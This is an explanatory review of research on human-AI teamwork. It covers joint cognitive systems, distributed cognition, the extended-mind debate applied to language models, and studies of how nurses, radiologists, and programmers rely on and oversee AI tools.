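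The master checked the positions on the chart and the map on the radar display, and both showed the ship on course. But the officers had plotted those positions from the GPS, and the map also relied on it, so he was consulting one faulty source twice, a form of correlation neglect. The Loran-C receiver, which used different signals, showed the true position when the crew looked at it after the grounding.

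The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's training, the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. In terms of coactive design, the ship had directability but lacked observability. When it veered at about 22:20, the second officer switched to manual steering at once, but he had five minutes left and didn't know where he was. The cues are much easier to notice for someone who knows how the voyage ended, and a single accident can't show how often such cues would have been enough.

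### Joint Activity Testing

Since 2020, Woods, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo of Ohio State University have been developing Joint Activity Testing to find a system's weaknesses before it goes into use, rather than in an inquiry after an accident. They test people and the AI together on cases that range from those the AI handles well to those it gets badly wrong, and they report the results for each kind of case separately.

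Their largest study appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, and they describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale that went up to 10. High concern for patients who had turned out to need emergency care counted as good performance, and so did low concern for those who hadn't. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), everyone saw a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers added AI support to it in four configurations:

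- no AI support
- a percentage giving the AI's prediction that the patient would need emergency attention
- AI annotations that picked out relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The annotations added little to the prediction and had a similar but weaker effect when shown alone.

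These percentages measure the shift in people's concern relative to how well they could tell emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate a typical emergency patient 7 and a typical non-emergency patient 4, a difference of 3 points. A loss of 120% would then be a shift of 3.6 points in the wrong direction, lowering the emergency patient's rating to 3.4, below the non-emergency patient's 4.

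An average would hide this. Suppose the AI is highly accurate in nine cases out of ten and badly misleading in the tenth. Taking the middle of each range, the gain is 60% in each of the nine cases and the loss is 108% in the tenth. The average gain is then 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or about 43%. On these figures, the average stays positive as long as the AI is right more than about 64% of the time. The hospital would probably buy the system, even though in one case in ten a nurse who would have spotted the emergency without the AI may miss it.

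The losses are striking because the nurses and the algorithm seemed to complement each other. The algorithm struggled with some routine cases that nurses working without AI found easy. But nurses misjudged those easy cases when they came with a misleading prediction, and further analysis suggested that they could not reliably recognise wrong predictions. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient. They don't attribute the errors to laziness or to nurses deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Rayo told the university that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

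Most of the participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects people. The participants also rated past cases, whereas a nurse on a ward can go to the bedside or notice an hour later that the patient looks worse. The study is therefore better evidence of how far a prediction shifts a first judgment than of whether ward staff would later correct it. Still, the effect is large, and the sample is far bigger than the 20 to 30 people in most of the laboratory's projects.

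Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, since a patch can introduce new weaknesses and no set of tests covers everything. They would rather help people notice and recover from failures that nobody foresaw. One of their design principles is that a machine should show people how its picture of the world is wrong, even when it hasn't detected the error itself. For example, an early-warning display could put the patient's rising heart rate beside a "low risk" rating so that the nurse can notice the conflict. In the experiment, though, the red bar influenced participants more than the raw data, which were also on the screen.

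### Human-AI joint cognitive systems

Others have revised the theory for machines that learn and act on their own initiative. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, argues that trust, control and situation awareness used to run only from the person to the machine, but can now run both ways because an AI can monitor its user's state and intentions and start actions itself. Xu therefore treats the AI as a potential collaborator, and suggests studying groups of people and AI agents as a "human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem". He accepts Shneiderman's worry that describing AI as a teammate may lead to a loss of human control, and answers that humans must keep the leading role and the final decision.

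Woods's 1985 consultant is a problem for that answer, because its user also had the final decision but could only rubber-stamp the machine's advice or ignore it. The nurses in the 2025 study had full authority over their ratings and still followed the misleading predictions. Xu also wants people and AI to divide the work dynamically according to their strengths. Johnson and colleagues had already worked on systems that do this, and found it hard to decide which tasks to reassign and when, because each change affects the rest of the work in ways that are difficult to predict.

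*From Joint Cognitive Systems to Human–AI Joint Cognitive Systems* (Nursing Science Quarterly, January 2026) critiques the framework and applies it to assessing risk in obstetric anaesthesia. It uses the nursing theorist Afaf Meleis's model for evaluating theories, which considers a theory's origins, principles and applications. Obstetric anaesthesia is a demanding case for the framework because a mother's condition can change within minutes, and a risk score calculated on admission may be out of date by the time she needs an anaesthetic.

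### Does the theory make testable predictions?

Much of the theory describes work without predicting how it will turn out. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties*, for example, uses the joint-system view to trace how information passes through the cockpit of a DC-9 airliner. Such an analysis can reveal a weak point that a list of tasks would miss, but no observation would prove the theory wrong. The idea of a substitution myth has the same problem, because any result fits the claim that automation may change people's work in complex ways. Coactive design requires "sufficient" observability, predictability and directability, and after an accident one can always say they were insufficient.

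Woods's claim about the computer consultant is testable, and it has held up only fairly well. Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had roughly the design he described. The meta-analysis found an average loss, which fits his claim, but his claim doesn't fit the gain it found when the person was the stronger member of the pair.

He also thought that machines should inform people instead of giving them solutions. The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind supports this view, since people did best when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. But in the nursing study, annotations that only pointed to data, without a prediction, still misled people, though less than the prediction did.

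A better test would vary how visible the same failure is. Researchers could cut the satellite signal to a GPS receiver in a simulator, alert one group of ship's officers with the small letters and another with a large warning across the chart, and time how long each group took to notice. If the large warning made no difference, the result would count against the theory's emphasis on observability.

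### Keeping control as a test of integration

On this account, a person and an AI are integrated if together they keep control of the process when conditions change or the AI fails. To test this, a clinic would pick cases that its AI handles well, moderately well and badly, and add a change such as a new scanner. It would then measure how accurately a radiologist working with the AI reads each kind of case and how soon she notices that something is wrong. She would also read comparable scans without the AI, for comparison.

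Suppose she is right on 80% of scans by herself, and the clinic is choosing between two displays for the same AI.

| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Average if the AI errs on 10% of scans | Average if it errs on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| With display A | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 75.5% |
| With display B | 90% | 75% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

In ordinary conditions the displays look equally good. But if a new scanner triples the AI's error rate, she does worse with display A than she would without the AI, while with display B she keeps most of her advantage.

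The test for live coordination also involves disruption, but it measures whether a team's messages adapt. This test measures what happens to the patients or the ship, so it can be applied to a radiologist and an AI that exchange hardly any messages. However, a radiologist who ignores her AI altogether would pass, because she loses nothing when it fails. The clinic therefore also has to check that, when the AI is working, she does better with it than without it.

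Passing the test shows only that the system can handle the disturbances somebody thought to try, and nobody had tried a Royal Majesty voyage without the satellite signal. The test also doesn't determine who should take over. In the robot contest, the operator could do almost nothing to help the robot keep its balance, because with a half-second delay the robot would already have fallen. Johnson's team kept control by making the walking as reliable as possible. Users may likewise be unable to help in some medical work if an AI becomes so much better than they are that they can't judge its answers. Control would then depend less on the person at the screen than on other safeguards, such as a second system that uses different data.

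## Distributed cognition and the extended mind

As an airliner slows to land, its crew must change the shape of its wings at particular speeds. Those speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ from flight to flight, and the crew needs them when it is busiest. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and licensed pilot, studied how crews keep track of the speeds and concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers them.

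Distributed cognition is the view that thinking can spread over people, tools and representations, and can be studied at that level. Like the theory of joint cognitive systems, it treats people and machines as one unit, but it focuses on how information moves inside the unit rather than whether the unit keeps control. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the stronger claim that a tool can become part of one person's mind. According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, the extended mind concerns an individual who has absorbed a resource, while distributed cognition concerns how people, tools and practices share the work.

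The stronger claim, that a tool can be part of a person's mind, is hard to reconcile with calibrated trust. For Clark and Chalmers, one sign that a tool has become part of someone's mind is that she accepts its output without checking it.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes the approach to landing in an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. Wings built for fast flight can't hold the aircraft up at low speed, so the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. If they do this too late, the aircraft may stall, and if they do it too early, the rushing air strains the panels. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the calculations.

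The speeds pass through a series of forms:

1. A panel shows the aircraft's weight, for example 121,600 pounds.
2. The pilot who is not flying opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds and props it where both can see it. The card gives 227 knots as the lowest safe speed with the panels in, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 for landing.
3. This pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the other repeats them.
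4. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of an airspeed dial.
5. As the aircraft slows, the needle nears a bug and the flying pilot calls out the next flap setting.
6. The other pilot moves a handle to the label that matches the call, and the wing changes shape.

The crew sets the bugs about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is time, and uses them later, when it is busier. Nobody then has to recall that the number was 177. The pilot only has to see that the needle is close to a marker and know which flap setting goes with it. Hutchins therefore objects to calling the bugs a memory aid. The pilots' own memories are no better than before, and the remembering now happens in a larger system that includes the card, the spoken numbers and the dials, so a complete theory of human memory wouldn't explain how the speeds on the card come to guide the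 use of the flap handle.

Studying cognition across the whole cockpit has a practical advantage for researchers. They can only infer what is in a pilot's head, but they can watch the crew read a number from a card, say it aloud and set it on a dial.

Watching closely also reveals uses that designers never planned. For the final approach, an orange bug about ten knots wide at its base marks the target speed. The pilot who is not flying must call out any difference of more than five knots, and can spot one without arithmetic by checking whether the needle still points at some part of the bug. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for a similar instrument didn't state the width of the base.

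The system also catches errors. Each pilot compares the two sets of bugs with each other and with the card, so if one of them hears 152 as 125, the mismatch is visible. But all these copies come from a single weight display. If that display is wrong, the card, the spoken numbers and both dials will agree and all be wrong, much as the chart and the radar map agreed on the Royal Majesty. The remaining safeguard would be the pilots' own sense of what speeds are normal for the aircraft.

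Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, but his account is simplified and follows an airline's manual, so it shows how the system works better than it shows how the system breaks down. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his approach improved on studies of single pilots but still does not adequately describe the cockpit as a joint system.

### Three kinds of distribution

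Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, proposed the theory as a foundation for research on how people use computers. They describe three ways in which thinking can spread:

- across the members of a group, as when one pilot reads out the speeds and the other sets them
- between people's heads and the things around them, as when a pilot's knowledge of the flap settings combines with the position of a needle
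- through time, when the results of earlier work change what later work is like, as the bugs do.

In a radiology clinic that uses AI, cognition is distributed in three ways. The AI and the radiologist share the work, with the AI finding last year's scan and the radiologist judging whether the patch has grown. She also combines her knowledge of anatomy with a mark on the screen. Finally, cognition is distributed over time, because a note she attaches today, saying that a shadow is only a scar, saves a colleague from having to work that out next year.

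Designers who don't know how people use a tool can destroy what makes it useful. Hollan and colleagues describe how manufacturers replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital strip known as a tape. Pilots had used the dial's layout to see where they were among the speeds that mattered, and had rarely thought of their speed as a number. The tapes removed the features they relied on, and the Boeing 737-700 later returned to the old design with an on-screen copy of the dial. To avoid such mistakes, Hollan and colleagues recommend cognitive ethnography, in which researchers learn the trade, record people at work and then design experiments around what they have seen. A clinic might do this before replacing a whiteboard with an AI-sorted list, because staff may also use the whiteboard to see who is reading what.

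Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States, whose work involves passing information among dispatchers, paramedics, firefighters and hospital staff. The clinicians saw possible benefits in AI, but they feared that unreliable output, poor sensitivity to context and extra steps in the work would disrupt the shared awareness that lets these groups coordinate. The interviews show what clinicians expect from AI, and its actual effects may differ.

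### When a tool becomes part of a mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers ask us to imagine a brain implant that rotates the shape just as the button does. We would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, so they see no good reason to exclude the button merely because it is outside the player's skull.

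Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. If we said instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, we would have to add a step about the notebook when explaining nearly everything he does.

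Four features of Otto's case support this conclusion:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. When he finds an entry, he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, past conscious endorsement, since people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them. They also treat the conditions as a matter of degree, so if someone often answers "I don't know" without opening her diary, its contents are less clearly among her beliefs. In 1998, they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, unless a user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

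### Would a language model qualify?

Many people now fit that description. A radiologist who asks a language model about every unfamiliar finding meets the condition of constancy, and she has easy access to the model. If she also accepts its answers automatically, she meets three of the four conditions. The service can fail, however, and New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services go down.

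The radiologist mostly fails the fourth condition, because a model composes answers that its user has never seen, whereas Otto's notebook contains what he once accepted. Dropping that condition, as Clark and Chalmers are willing to do, doesn't remove the difficulty. Otto's belief has a definite content before he looks, because the page already reads "53rd Street". If the radiologist's model would recommend a biopsy in seven out of ten attempts at the same question and a follow-up scan in the other three, there is no single answer for her to have believed before she asks.

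Stored notes are a better candidate. If she tells an AI that she wants a second reading of every dense scan, and it keeps a record of this, that record is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes an interview in which Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI, provided the outside information is properly integrated with what they know.

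The Tetris argument requires less than the four conditions do, because it concerns a process rather than a lasting belief. A radiologist who works through a puzzling case by typing half-formed ideas, reading the replies and revising them might be thinking with the model even if she believes little of what it produces. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept, between intention and extended cognition, for generative systems that contribute during an act such as writing or drawing. It also warns of creative atrophy. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' thinking and make them more passive. Unlike the Tetris player, who presses a button to help solve a problem, a student who accepts a finished essay may have no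 problem left to think about.

### Automatic endorsement against calibrated trust

Clark and Chalmers treat automatic endorsement as a sign of integration, but it is also a warning sign of poor calibration. A person who accepts every answer overtrusts any system that errs, and her trust has no resolution, meaning it does not vary with the system's reliability.

The conflict is mild for Otto because he wrote the entries himself, but even people's own records can mislead them. In an experiment described in New Scientist, researchers slipped an extra word into lists that people had typed, and the people often failed to notice. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto except that he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. On their account, he believes the museum is on 51st Street. By the same reasoning, if a radiologist has absorbed an AI into her thinking and it gives her a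 wrong answer, she has a false belief of her own. Calling the AI part of her mind changes how we describe the mistake but does not make the patient safer.

One way to reduce the conflict is to check a tool's record on a kind of question instead of checking each answer. Suppose the radiologist asks a model 100 questions a month about scanner settings, of which it gets 99 right, and 100 about rare tumours, of which it gets 80 right. If she accepts every answer, she accepts 21 wrong ones. If she checks only the answers about tumours, and her checks catch every error, she accepts one wrong answer and checks half as many as if she checked them all. The model could then count as part of her mind for scanner settings while remaining an outside adviser on tumours. Clark and Chalmers allow for this when they suggest that a trusted person might play the notebook's role only in specific domains.

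This arrangement works only while the record is up to date, so she would need to keep checking a random sample of the answers about settings in case an update makes them worse.

Another reply is that trust is only one of several dimensions of integration. The philosopher Richard Heersmink rejects the yes-or-no question of whether a tool is part of the mind. *The Over-Extended Mind?* (Meacham and Prado Casanova, 2018) quotes his proposal of a spectrum that depends on how information flows between person and tool, how accessible the tool is, and how durable the coupling is. His fuller 2015 account has eight dimensions, which the table applies to Otto and to a radiologist who has used the same chatbot for a year.

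| Dimension | Otto's notebook | The radiologist's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | He writes in it and reads from it | Each reply depends on her messages, and her next message on the reply |
| Reliability of access | Nearly always with him | Fails in an outage |
| Durability | Years | A year, but the provider may replace the model |
| Trust | Nearly complete | Varies with the question |
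| Ease of use, without attention to the tool | High | High once she has had practice |
| Ease of understanding what it provides | High | High for the wording, low for how it reached the answer |
| Fit to the individual | Made by and for him | Low, unless it stores notes about her |
| Change in the user's own abilities | Large | Depends on how she uses it |

On this account, she can trust the chatbot selectively and still be closely integrated with it in other respects. But the dimensions of integration have no common scale, so there is no way to tell whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in another.

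Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Extended Cognitive Hygiene*, he writes that people "need to become better estimators of what to trust and when". This brings his position close to Lee and See's, and some way from the example of Otto, who consults his notebook without estimating whether to trust it.

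Meacham and Prado Casanova argue that some friction between a person and a digital tool can be good. A user who no longer notices a familiar tool may also lose track of which parts of a decision came from it, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. They suggest that designers should sometimes interrupt the user deliberately. Requiring a radiologist to read a scan before she sees the AI's marks is one such interruption, and on their view it is worthwhile even though it makes the radiologist and the AI less integrated.

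### Part of the mind, or only useful to it

The best-known critics of the extended mind, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, argue that a notebook can be coupled to a person's thinking, meaning that each affects the other, without being part of it. They accuse the extended mind's defenders of confusing these two relations, and joke that a pencil doesn't think that two and two make four just because it is coupled to a mathematician. Several of the main critics and defenders, including Clark, wrote for *The Extended Mind*, a 2010 collection edited by Richard Menary.

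Clark replies that a neuron doesn't think by itself any more than a pencil does, yet it is part of a system that thinks, so the question is whether a pencil or notebook can be such a part too. Adams and Aizawa therefore need some property that the parts of a mind have and notebooks lack. They suggest that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on a page means something only because people have agreed on how to read it. Clark answers that some of what happens in a mind depends on convention as well. Someone who solves a logic puzzle by picturing overlapping circles is thinking, even though the circles have meaning only by convention.

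A language model complicates this dispute because it does much more than a notebook. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a model has meaning in its own right. If nothing does, Adams and Aizawa's objection applies to the model as it does to the notebook. If something does, the model begins to look like a second thinker. Clark and Chalmers also considered cases involving a second thinker. They suggest that a waiter at a customer's favourite restaurant might hold her beliefs about which dishes she likes, provided there is a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility.

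Robert Rupert accepts that people depend heavily on tools but denies that the tools are part of their minds. On his view, cognition is embedded, which means it takes place inside the person and makes clever use of the environment. He argues that this view explains the same facts more simply, because psychologists don't have to redraw the boundaries of what they study. He also argues that notebooks differ from human memory. For example, people remember words better if they have produced the words themselves, while an entry in a notebook is equally easy to read whoever composed it.

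Defenders of the extended mind reply that such details don't decide whether something is a memory. We would still say that a person remembered things if her brain lacked this quirk but stored facts and used them to guide her actions. Some defenders also drop the requirement that the outside part resemble an inner one. *Enacting Media* describes this "second wave" of the theory, which holds that tools matter because they complement what brains can do. That fits AI better, since a system that merely copied a radiologist's memory would add little. But it weakens the original argument, which depended on the button and the notebook doing what something in the head might do. On Rupert's account, a useful tool outside the mind would complement its user too.

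For most uses of a language model, Rupert's description seems simpler. The same model serves millions of other people, works while the radiologist is asleep, and can change overnight without her doing anything. Treating it as part of her mind does not help predict what she will do. With the notes it keeps for her, the two descriptions are about as evenly matched as they are with Otto's notebook.

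### Looking for integration in hand movements

Some researchers have tried to detect integration in the laboratory. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) drew on an idea from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter who is hammering smoothly attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer, but if the head comes loose, the carpenter's attention shifts to the hammer. They looked for this shift in hand movements.

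Six students used a computer mouse to keep a moving dot near the centre of the screen while counting backwards by threes. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around at random for three seconds, making the mouse seem faulty, then returned to normal.

The researchers looked for pink noise, a pattern in which small variations in movement are related over long stretches of time. Some scientists take it as a sign that the parts of a system influence one another so closely that no part has a fixed role of its own. To measure it, Dotov and colleagues took the hand's acceleration, added it up over time, and cut the result into windows of n measurements. In each window they removed the straight-line trend and calculated the typical size of what was left, F(n). They then repeated this for windows of different lengths and estimated the exponent α (alpha) in

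F(n) ∝ n^α

If each movement is unrelated to those before it, α is 0.5, and windows four times as long have fluctuations twice as large (4^0.5 = 2). For pink noise, α is 1, and the fluctuations are four times as large.

While the mouse worked normally, α was clearly above 0.5. It fell when the mouse misbehaved and recovered afterwards. Dotov and colleagues conclude that the person and the mouse formed one system, which the fault temporarily disrupted. In a second experiment, the nine people analyzed also counted more slowly during the fault, as they would if the mouse had begun to take up some of their attention.

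α dropped only partially, staying just above 0.5 even with the faulty mouse. Dotov and colleagues think this makes sense, since they had adjusted the fault so that people could still use the mouse. The method may also have hidden part of the effect. They calculated α over five-second blocks, so any block that covered the three-second fault also contained at least two seconds of normal use.

A more serious problem is that the fault consisted of random jumps. A hand correcting for random jumps will move more randomly, which would lower α whether or not the person and mouse had formed a single system. Researchers could test this by keeping the mouse working normally and making the target jump at random. If α fell just as much, the drop would reflect the disturbance, not the person's relation to the tool. Meacham and Prado Casanova, who rely on the experiment, acknowledge that cognitive scientists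 still dispute whether pink noise indicates this kind of integration.

### What a measure for conversational AI would need

Mouse movement is continuous, but a chatbot conversation comes in turns. An hour might contain 30 messages, too few to analyze for patterns over many time scales. Researchers would need a richer record, such as keystrokes and eye movements, or many weeks of use. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, similarly wants researchers to measure how people and AI adapt to each other, break down and recover over time, instead of judging only what they produce.

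Researchers would also need to introduce a fault, and a chatbot's faults can be harder to notice than a mouse pointer that jumps about. If researchers secretly replaced a chatbot with a weaker model for five messages, its answers might read just as smoothly and the user might carry on undisturbed. Her typing would then show the same pattern as with a working system, even though she was accepting false answers. An unchanged pattern could mean that the user and the chatbot are integrated or that she isn't paying attention, so the measure would have to include whether she noticed the errors.

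Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI's over repeated interaction. Mutual information is how much we learn about one from knowing the other. For yes-or-no decisions that go each way half the time, it ranges from 0 bits, if the two are unrelated, to 1 bit, if one always reveals the other.

Two readers can score well on this measure without interacting. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read 90% of scans correctly without seeing the other's readings, half the scans show a tumour, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 82% of the scans, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. That gives about 0.32 bits of mutual information. If the radiologist copies the AI, the measure reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Gutoreva and colleagues call such unthinking delegation "cognitive surrender"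 and regard it as a danger, so they would not want a measure that rewards it. They also propose recording how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which would help to distinguish copying from independent agreement.

*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* (Biempica, 2026) considers mutual manipulability, a test philosophers of science use to decide what counts as part of a mechanism. A valve is part of how the heart pumps because blocking the valve changes the pumping, and making the heart pump harder changes what the valve does. To apply the test to a person using an AI, researchers would alter the AI's answers and see whether the person's reasoning changed, then alter her reasoning, perhaps by giving her a new clue, and see whether the AI's answers changed. Copying the AI's answers fails the test because her reasoning doesn't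 affect the AI. But an ordinary conversation with a colleague passes, so the test alone can't distinguish a part of someone's mind from a good partner.

### The tests of integration these views imply

On Hutchins's account, a person and an AI are integrated if the information a task needs passes between them in forms each can use, so that together they remember or work out something neither does alone. A clinic could test this by following one fact, such as that a patch on a scan has grown by four millimetres since last year. A researcher would check whether the AI found the old scan, whether its mark showed the growth or only a score, whether the radiologist put the figure in her report, and whether the surgeon saw it. The researcher would then remove one link, for example by hiding the mark, and see whether the fact still reached the surgeon by another route.

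On Clark and Chalmers's account, an AI is part of a radiologist's mind only if it plays the role that her memory plays. To test this, a researcher would record how often she consults the AI when it is relevant, how long she takes to get an answer, how often she acts on it without checking, and whether she had approved the information before. Dotov and colleagues' experiment adds a test of whether she stops noticing the AI while it works and notices it again when it fails.

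Checking counts in favor of a system under the test for distributed cognition, but against it under the test for the extended mind. When two pilots compare their dials, the comparison is part of the cockpit's memory, and skipping it would make the system worse. A radiologist who compares every answer from her AI with another source also does well by Hutchins's standard, but she fails the extended mind's condition of automatic endorsement. The tests also differ on who has to be involved. An AI that sends its findings straight to the surgeon could be part of the hospital's memory without being part of anyone's mind.

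Clark and Chalmers also disagree with the test of control. They point out that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the person's brain would, and they take this as a reason to count the tool as part of the person's thinking. By their reasoning, if a radiologist's readings got much worse whenever the AI was down, that would be evidence that she and the AI had become one system. Hollnagel and Woods would instead see a system that loses control when one of its parts fails.

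## Trust and teamwork in long-term use at work

It takes weeks or months to see whether someone has come to depend on an AI, but most experiments on trust and teamwork last a single session. At work, people choose their own tasks, often find out late or never whether an answer was right, and share the checking with colleagues. Few researchers have studied people using AI at work over long periods, and most of them have studied programmers, because software companies keep detailed records of who changed what and when.

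### Do people know whether AI helps them?

To decide how far to rely on an AI, people need to know roughly how well they work with and without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers know this. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

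The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. They were also selective about the AI's output, accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. But a person can judge each suggestion sensibly and still misjudge whether asking for it was worth the time. The developers were free not to use AI on any task, and would presumably have avoided it more often if they had known it was slowing them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a person may reasonably accept a slower pace for that.

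With only 16 developers, the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also think it partly reflects the setting, since the developers knew their projects very well and the codebases averaged over a million lines. People can also underestimate their gains from AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the METR trial with an experiment on a well-defined programming task, where people estimated their gain at about 35% but actually gained more.

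METR's later work makes the slowdown look out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people who valued AI most were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

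That reluctance shows how much these developers trusted AI. It is weaker evidence that AI helped them, since the developers of 2025 had also been confident. In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median estimate was that AI multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ if, for example, a researcher quickly builds an interactive chart that would once have taken days but that the project hardly needs.

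METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven people gave answers of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. AI probably speeds up many programmers now, but their own sense of the speedup is still a poor measure of its size.

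### How oversight changes with experience

The people in METR's trials decided task by task whether to use AI. With a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself, they also decide how closely to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users of its own agent, Claude Code, make that decision. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

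Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, their trust has become better calibrated, and perhaps higher in resolution too. But complacent users would also approve more, and a higher rate of interruption does not rule out complacency. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns are going wrong, and an experienced user interrupts 90 turns, a rate of 9%. That rate is the same whether 60 of the interrupted turns are faulty, which would mean she is monitoring the agent well, or only nine are, which is no better than interrupting at random.

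In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. New users interrupt less partly because they approve each step by default. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group.

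Better evidence of calibration would connect oversight to results, and Anthropic has limited evidence of this kind from its own employees. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, employees of the company that makes the agent are unusual users, and Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded.

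People also oversaw agents less closely on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this safeguard depends on how well the agent detects its own uncertainty.

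Anthropic warns that these habits may not carry over from coding to other fields, because people can run and test code before they use it. A radiologist who let an AI file reports and stepped in only when one looked odd might not learn of a missed tumour for a year.

### Who checks the extra work

A programmer who lets an agent run unsupervised can still read the finished code, and in most companies a colleague reads it too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review by colleagues at a mid-sized software company, using 196,212 proposed code changes from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year.

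| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

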